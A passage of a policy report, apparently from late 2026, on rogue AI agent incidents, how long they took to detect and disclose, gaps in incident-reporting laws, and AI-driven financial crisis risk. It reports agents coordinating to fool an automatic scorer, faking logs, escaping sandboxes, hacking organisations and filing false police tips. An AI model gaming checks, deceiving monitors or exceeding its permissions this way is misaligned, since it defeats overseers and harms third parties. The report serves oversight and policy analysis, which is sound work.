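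OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July but did not shut down another version from the same family until 29 July. A developer can take ten days to find every copy of a model it wants to switch off, even in an emergency with its whole staff on alert.

Authorities outside law enforcement mostly learned of the attack from these disclosures. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which considered the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Officials in California said the attack fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local.

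### What METR and Redwood agreed to leave out

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, together with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They had also spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

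The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's earlier public explanation was that the agents were after the test's solutions.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, so the inquiry did not cover the warning signs in May or the week in which OpenAI discovered its role. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune gives 7 July as the starting date.

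The two sides also agreed on seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh question, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
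- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes would work.

An authority would need answers to the last three questions to judge whether OpenAI would notice another incident in time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. He thought the researchers had done a good job but had hardly covered the company's organisational failures. The inquiry may also have been narrow for innocent reasons, since the investigators had little time and OpenAI was still working out what had happened.

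OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mention, one of which covers details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The investigators could not run that model themselves and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

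Agents had also faked parts of the log in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments meant to deceive the scorer, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A public authority repeating it would need a similar budget as well as the data.

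### Cases found in old records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports that the company searched more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had entered another organisation's systems.

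Incidents this rare are easy to miss. If each of the three occurred in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

SecurityWeek reports that the full search also missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. That batch recorded a fourth break-in, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apparently nobody stepped in to stop the session, which Infosecurity Magazine says ended only when the model had used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process.

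It is still unclear whether anyone noticed the first three break-ins when they happened. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar said that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed this. The office asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a firm involved in the tests, had seen anything unusual before 23 July. It also asked whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

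In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents in which its models had used ordinary websites in ways nobody intended. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

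Another model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

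Both agencies had evidence of the incidents in their own systems for weeks or months, but there is no sign that either suspected AI before Anthropic contacted them. A false tip or a half-finished form is easier to overlook than a break-in, which a victim can notice because something is missing or a stranger has logged in. Agencies receive plenty of false tips and half-finished forms from careless people, and these looked the same.

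### Cases that companies were slow to disclose

On 18 June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI had known for a month by then and sent its message about the breach to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

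Waiting may have helped OpenAI avoid some mistakes, but the agency that runs the portal could have checked its own logs in August if it had known there was something to look for.

Journalists brought two other cases to light. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google confirmed the case in September, so it had probably known since about July. Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident.

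Less is known about Meta's case. Mission Local says that Meta made it public and that it involved unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

### How long it took

The table gives the detection lag separately for the developer, an authority and the public. Where only the month of an event is known, the count starts on the last day of that month, so the true lag is at least the number shown. Blank cells and dashes mark missing information.

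| Incident | Date of event | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Authority told | Public told | Lag in days (developer / authority / public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 9 / ≤5 / 5 |
| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | About 10 August | 10 September | By 23 September | About 53 / 84 / ≤97 |
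| Claude models in three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 21–30 July | | 30 July | ≥82 / – / ≥91 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in a third party's system | January | Anthropic | August | | September | ≥182 / – / ≥213 |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | | AISI | | | 4 August | – / – / – |
| Gemini in three companies | May | | About July | | September | – / – / ≥93 |
| Meta's case | | | | | By early September | – / – / – |
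| OpenAI agents on a German website | May | | | | Early September | – / – / ≥93 |
| Claude's visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | Late September | 9 October | 9 October | ≥113 / ≥131 / ≥131 |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 / 81 / 83 |
| OpenAI agent's use of an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI | 20 September | | By 25 September | 0 / – / ≤5 |
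| Reports from Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs | | | | | November | – / – / – |

Each lag combines the time the developer took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell someone. For the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic took 72 days to notice and nine more to tell the police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", but even if Anthropic had told them as soon as it noticed, on 28 September, they would have heard more than ten weeks after the tip. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about 53 days to notice and another 31 to tell the government. The Gemini incident is the clearest case of a company waiting to disclose something it already knew.

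On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. The quick detection suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved since July, though an alert does not automatically stop an agent.

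### Who found the incidents

The developer noticed first in six of the eight cases where the finder is known. A victim, Hugging Face, noticed one, and a government tester noticed the other. Journalists made the Gemini and German cases public, but it is unclear who first noticed either.

Britain's AISI, the government tester, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But AISI depends on companies for access to their models, and in September Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had withheld a newer one, Mythos 5.1, from the institute.

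Regulators using legal powers found none of the incidents in the table, partly because the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August, after most of these events. Regulators may also have made discoveries that they have kept confidential. California came closest to a known discovery when it obtained a count of incidents from OpenAI by subpoena, but it already knew to ask OpenAI because of the Hugging Face attack.

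The record gives some support to the companies' claim that they are willing to be open. Anthropic found and published its first three break-ins without any journalist or regulator asking about them. It also published the January case, although doing so made its first search look incomplete, and it itself reported the visa applications to the government. OpenAI voluntarily reported six further incidents in September. A company that wanted to hide as much as possible probably would not have searched 141,000 runs and announced the results.

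But several of these discoveries depended on earlier ones. OpenAI recognised its role when it compared evidence with Hugging Face. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic's work with METR uncovered the January case. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or dealt with it quietly, Anthropic might have found its own cases much later or not at all.

### Incidents missing from the count

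The table includes only incidents that have surfaced, so the true total is probably higher. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. That category is broader than break-ins, so METR's total is not directly comparable with the table's.

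A search that finds no incidents does not prove that none happened. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. Anthropic's first search seemed complete until the company found a missing batch.

The observed lags are probably too short for a similar reason. Suppose ten incidents happen on the same day and one surfaces at the end of each month for the next ten months. After five months, an observer has seen five incidents with an average lag of three months. The average for all ten is five and a half months, but the observer has not yet seen the five slowest cases. Similarly, any incidents from the autumn of 2026 that surfaced by November must have done so quickly.

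The published cases could also overstate the average lag, because developers probably catch many minor incidents within minutes and never publish them. Such incidents might make up a large share of OpenAI's unpublished cases. But including them would not change how long the break-ins in the table went unnoticed, and those are the cases in which an outside organisation needed a warning.

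## Do incident-reporting rules warn authorities early enough?

For the most part, incident-reporting rules do not warn authorities early enough. The American state laws on frontier models mostly require a report only after an incident has killed or injured someone. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly caused such harm by the end of November 2026. European rules cover more, but lawyers dispute whether they apply to tests of unreleased models.

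Even a strict reporting rule has no effect until the developer notices the incident. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the Australian government's warning about the Medicare portal forward from 84 days after the breach to about 56. For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the same deadline would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip.

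### What each rule requires

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do testing and internal use count? | Do near misses count? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to provoke | Only some cases of deception | Up to $1 million per violation |
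| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (binding from January 2027) | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | The state | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act (binding) and Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Disputed | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
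| US securities rule (binding on public companies) | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | Investors, through a public filing | Only if investors would care | No | Action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| US state data-breach laws (binding) | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies | The people affected, sometimes regulators | Only if such data is exposed | No | Varies |
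| Super Intelligence Force's demand (no known legal force) | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Yes | Unclear | None announced |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 (voluntary) | An agent gets around its operator's controls without being told to | None fixed | CAISSI and the NSA | Yes | Yes | None |

According to CNA, no general federal law requires a developer to tell anyone that its model has behaved dangerously. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to disclose it unless the behaviour leads to a data breach, harms consumers or matters to investors.

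The securities rule is a poor substitute. It defines a cybersecurity incident by the danger to the company's own systems or data, so a break-in by the company's AI agent into someone else's systems may not count. The incident must also be important to investors. A loss of $100 million is 0.005% of the value of a company worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, although damage to the company's reputation could make even a small incident important to them.

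All 50 states have data-breach laws, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data. These laws also mainly require the breached organisation to report. An agent's victim might therefore have to report an attack that the agent's developer could lawfully keep secret.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count in California

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". An analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gives the definition, which has four parts:

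- access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or their theft or modification, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

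OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic, so only the part about deception could have applied. It arguably did, since the agents faked parts of their logs and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than dishonesty towards OpenAI. But the fakes investigators found were meant to fool the automatic scorer, and somebody would still have had to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has little reason to conclude that the risk increased.

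A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, because an emergency office does not need a report on every stolen password. But the definition also excludes events the office would surely want to know about.

Just before the bill's final passage in September 2025, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", as the committee puts it. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee doesn't name the categories, but the part of the definition on model weights has a similar limit, because it covers only incidents that result in death or injury. If thieves copied the weights of Kestrel, the imaginary unreleased model, in March and used them in an attack that injured people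 in December, this part would not require a report until December, even if the developer knew about the theft in March.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When no reports arrive, the state can't easily tell whether companies are ignoring the law or have had no reportable incidents. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators an anonymised, and possibly very short, annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

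OpenAI now wants a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to a proposal quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the quoted passage doesn't specify what a company would have to report or how quickly. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

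### What OpenAI told the EU

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew. If that is right, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, about a day after recognising its own role in the Hugging Face attack.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for its signatories, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The main practical difference from California's rules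 is that signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

It is less certain that the law required OpenAI to report. Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, which caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts also doubt whether the Act covers tests before a model is on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replies that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer would not have to report an escape that its staff stopped at the last moment.

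Early notice did not give the Commission everything it needed, so its AI Office wrote to both companies asking for more information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Hardwareluxx notes that it is not publicly known whether the companies are legally required to answer.

Outsiders can't check whether companies report on time either. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a German website as a message board from May to July. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived.

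### Why a rule based on harm warns late

Suppose that each time an agent escapes its sandbox, there is a 2% chance that the escape causes harm serious enough to report, whatever the outcomes of other escapes. The 2% figure is invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

If each escape independently has a chance p of causing reportable harm, the first report comes on average with escape number 1/p, and the chance of no report after n escapes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.02, the first report comes on average with the 50th escape, and the chance of no report after 80 escapes is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. An authority that relied on such reports could therefore wrongly conclude, even after 80 escapes, that they never happen. If near misses counted, the developer would have to report the first escape it noticed.

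A run of harmless escapes is also weak evidence that escapes are safe. Even if 3.7% of escapes caused reportable harm, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that 80 in a row caused none.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Agents can learn from each other, as they did through OpenAI's message board, so harm may come in clusters after a long quiet period. The risk may also grow as agents become more capable. Suppose it is 1% for each of the first 40 escapes, 2% for each of the next 40 and 4% after that. The chance of no report after 80 escapes is then about 30%, yet the next escape is four times as likely to cause harm as the first. Better safeguards could instead lower the risk, but harm reports alone would be slow to reveal that too.

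Even when a rule covers the right events, a long deadline can let the report arrive too late. On 27 June OpenAI's responders saw agents using an internal server as a message board, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. If the law had made this a reportable near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. The staff on call might not have recognised the activity as something to report, though.

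### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the think tank in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
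4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, so that companies have less to fear from an early and candid report.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

Extending reporting rules to near misses and internal testing would do the most to make warnings earlier. Most of the other proposals would give an authority better information after the first report. Hugging Face, for example, knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. Checking repairs could also prevent a repeat like the one in July, when agents got back online within about a day of OpenAI resuming its tests.

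The EU's rules also fall short here. GovAI notes that they don't require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of its lessons with other developers.

### Too many reports

A rule requiring companies to report near misses could overwhelm officials with reports. Anthropic has said that about 30,000 of its agents are active at any time. If each of those 30,000 slots produced one near miss a year, that company alone would send about 82 reports a day. Most would be trivial, and an official might overlook an important one.

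A rule can limit this by setting a minimum severity and accepting minor cases in batches. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, so that not every odd event has to go through the same channel. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, accepts part of this idea. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for several channels that reinforce each other and give the right people information they can act on.

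The harder problem is deciding what counts as a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines it as an event that could have caused harm but did not, and says that experts had not agreed on a common definition of an AI incident by July 2025. If an AI agent attempts a blocked action in a sandbox, the attempt could have caused harm only if the block might have failed. Companies that judge this differently would send very different numbers of reports, and the most careful company might look the most dangerous because it reported the most events.

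### Self-incrimination and the lesson from aviation

As Hoefer points out, the facts that make a report useful to officials can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings confidential in court. This may also keep the most candid document from safety officials.

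*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests two ways to encourage openness. Regulators could protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. In a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they report in good faith. Protecting companies from liability may make it harder for the victim of an attack to prove what the developer knew. A narrow version of the protection would stop others from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

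Punishment can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If Anthropic had faced a large fine for each break-in it found in its old test runs, its managers would have had a reason not to search them. It makes more sense to punish a company for deleting its logs or hiding an incident than for finding one.

The best-known evidence that confidentiality helps comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia as it approached an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

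The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over handling the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that confidentiality encourages reporting and that a well-staffed office can handle large numbers of reports.

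The comparison has limits:

- Reports to NASA are voluntary, so they reveal kinds of danger but not how common each kind is.
- The system works alongside mandatory accident reporting and independent crash investigators and does not replace them.
- Pilots have a strong personal interest in safe flying, since they are on board.
- There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report about 1,200 agents in a hacking test would identify the company even without its name.

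NASA's role as a neutral recipient is probably the easiest part to copy. An American engineer who notices a near miss today has nowhere comparable to report it.

### What the US government has asked for since October

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Days later, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. The Force responded that developers must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* quotes the Force as saying this is not optional and it will not tolerate late reports.

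The Force announced no penalty, and according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the published account does not explain how officials would check compliance. On 17 October, Clayton still said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). So the demand seems to rest on political pressure rather than a specific law. That pressure may be strong for companies that want government contracts.

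At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches and other incidents. He has technical staff and can handle classified information. But the Pentagon also buys AI from the leading developers, and Anthropic sued it over the supply-chain label. By aviation's standard, this makes the Pentagon an odd choice to receive reports of a company's most embarrassing mistakes.

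On 16 October the federal bodies NIST (which houses the testing centre CAISSI), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

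OpenAI's message board and the visa applications would probably both have met this definition. Under the guidance, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Companies should also keep logs that agents cannot alter, and cross-check key facts using models from a different family than the model under investigation.

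Its definition does not count an action as uninstructed if an attacker told the agent to take it. That would exclude the espionage campaign that used Claude, even though the victims need a warning just as much. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is written for AI developers. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached somebody outside those companies. His complaint is fair, although Mitiga sells security services to the kinds of organisations affected.

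NIST plans more guidance, but none of it creates a duty to report incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the agency may add a section on misuse and malfunction to its main incident-response guidance and will study what AI incident reports should contain.

Congress could create one, and several proposals are waiting:

- PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill under which developers would report dangerous capabilities, so a warning could come before any incident.
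- A July bill from Congressman Ted Lieu would make AI companies report incidents and faults to the government and prepare responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).
- Anthropic's own draft would have developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

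By Saxena's count, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump can veto it.

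A federal law could also weaken existing reporting duties. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on incident reporting, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress replaced the state rules with another requirement to report only serious harm, the single national system would still warn officials late.

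## Could financial supervisors detect a crisis that starts in private AI systems?

Incident-reporting rules depend on a company noticing that one of its systems has gone wrong. In a financial crisis, the damage might come from every firm's AI system acting at once, each doing exactly what its owner wanted, so no single firm would have an incident to report.

Financial supervisors, the authorities that oversee banks, funds and markets, have powers that AI regulators lack. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) point out in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that firms must report some of their data routinely and that supervisors can demand almost all of the rest later. If these supervisors would miss a crisis building up in private AI systems, an AI regulator with weaker powers would have little chance of detecting it.

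As of November 2026, nobody has shown that any financial crisis started in private AI systems. The concern is based on theory, older crashes and gaps in what supervisors measure.

### Ten firms and one model

Suppose ten investment firms each hold $1 billion of the same bond, which trades at 100. Buyers will take $3 billion of it in a day without the price moving much. Each firm tells its supervisor that if the price fell to 95, it could sell its whole holding within a day and lose about $50 million. Each report is reasonable and makes the firm look safe.

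All ten firms use the same trading model, which sells everything when the price falls to 95. They then try to sell $10 billion to buyers who want $3 billion. If each further $1 billion lowers the price by two points, the price ends at 81. The firms get 90.1 on average and lose about $99 million each, twice what they reported. The first to sell get 95 and the last get about 82.

If five of the firms used a different model that led each to buy $500 million at 95, the price would hold, because buyers would want $5.5 billion and the other five firms would be selling only $5 billion.

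A supervisor who added up the reports would know that the ten firms held $10 billion of the bond. That isn't alarming by itself, since investors often hold far more of a bond than they trade in a day. To see the danger, the supervisor would also need to know that all ten firms would sell at the same price. A firm with a simple rule could report that price, but a firm whose model learned its behaviour from data might not know it.

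Something similar has happened with much simpler technology. In the 1980s many American funds bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy that sold stock futures automatically as share prices fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) names portfolio insurance and computerised trading as contributors to the crash. So the danger doesn't depend on advanced AI, and the question is whether AI makes it worse.

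### Danielsson and Uthemann's argument

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, who writes in a personal capacity, think it does. They set out the argument most fully for policymakers in their brief *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025).

Such a crisis starts with a choice every bank faces after a shock: stay or run. Staying means holding its assets or even buying what others are selling cheaply, while running means selling risky assets and withdrawing money it has lent. If a crisis follows, the first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt.

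Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bank loses 1 if it runs, whatever happens. If it stays, it gains 1 if the shock passes and loses 10 if a crisis follows. A bank that puts the chance of a crisis at q should expect to do better by staying when (1 − q) − 10q > −1, or when q is below 2/11, about 18%. Once one bank's estimate passes 18% and it sells, falling prices push up every other bank's estimate. Economists call such decisions strategic complements, because one bank's choice to run gives the others more reason to run.

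AI speeds up financial crises because a model can process news and prices and place orders in seconds. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

AI may also make banks behave alike. When banks disagree about a shock, some buy while others sell, and the shock fades. But the best models are so expensive to train that most banks will have to get them from a few suppliers. The models learn from similar data, and their owners all want them to maximise profit. Competing models also react to each other's trades. Many banks could therefore pass the 18% mark at the same time.

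Supervisors don't have the data they would need to foresee a crisis that starts in private AI systems. They would have to know which models each bank uses, what it uses them for, and how those models would react to a shock. Authorities collect little of this information, and the law often stops them from combining what they do have.

Supervisors could even misread the data they have. When a shock is small, the models stay in the market and buy, which reduces price swings. A supervisor who sees smaller swings might conclude that AI has made the system safer, although the rare large shocks have become more dangerous.

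Part of this argument comes from a mathematical model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024). The model shows how AI could make crises faster and more severe, but it is not evidence that AI has done so. It treats AI as a rational agent that maximises a goal, which fits a specialised trading program better than a chatbot that summarises research for a human trader.

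An experiment at the US Federal Reserve gives some reason for doubt. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat a classic trading experiment on herding. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and followed the crowd less. But they could be induced to herd by instructions to maximise profit, which is what a trading firm would want. A laboratory game can't show what happens when real firms face bankruptcy.

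It is also uncertain whether firms that share a supplier will behave alike. Two banks can give the same model different instructions, data and limits, and end up on opposite sides of a trade. A common supplier is still a reason for supervisors to look more closely.

### The comparison with 2008

Before the 2008 crisis, banks packaged risky American mortgages into securities and sold slices of them around the world. Banks kept many of the safest-looking and the riskiest slices themselves, and their models measured the risk of those slices poorly. Danielsson and Uthemann write that nobody had an overview of the market for such products. Authorities had not collected the necessary data, and they could not legally combine much of the existing data to study system-wide risk.

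The insurer AIG, for example, had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities for many banks, each of which could regard itself as protected. But AIG had promised more in total than it could pay, and the US government had to rescue it in September 2008.

Authorities have closed some of the gaps by requiring firms to report many more of their trades, including the kind of contract that AIG sold. But barriers to sharing data remain between countries, between authorities in the same country, and sometimes between the supervisors and statisticians of a single central bank.

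The comparison with AIG may understate the problem with AI. AIG's promises were written contracts that somebody could have added up. Better reporting of trades would not reveal how a model will react to a price it has never encountered, because that isn't written down anywhere.

Supervisors can also identify the important data more easily after a crisis than before it. According to the crisis database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, a typical rich country has a systemic crisis one year in 43. Each crisis differs in its details, so supervisors have few examples to learn from. An authority that had demanded every mortgage record in 2006 would still have had to pick the right warning out of many false ones.

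### What supervisors know now

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked its members in early 2025 how they monitor AI. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes the answers of 28 authorities. A large majority collect data on the use of AI, mostly by surveying firms. Fewer than half collect it every year, and none collects it more often. Most of the surveys and reports are voluntary.

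Applied to the ten firms, the FSB's findings look like this:

| What a supervisor would need to know | What supervisors have |
|---|---|
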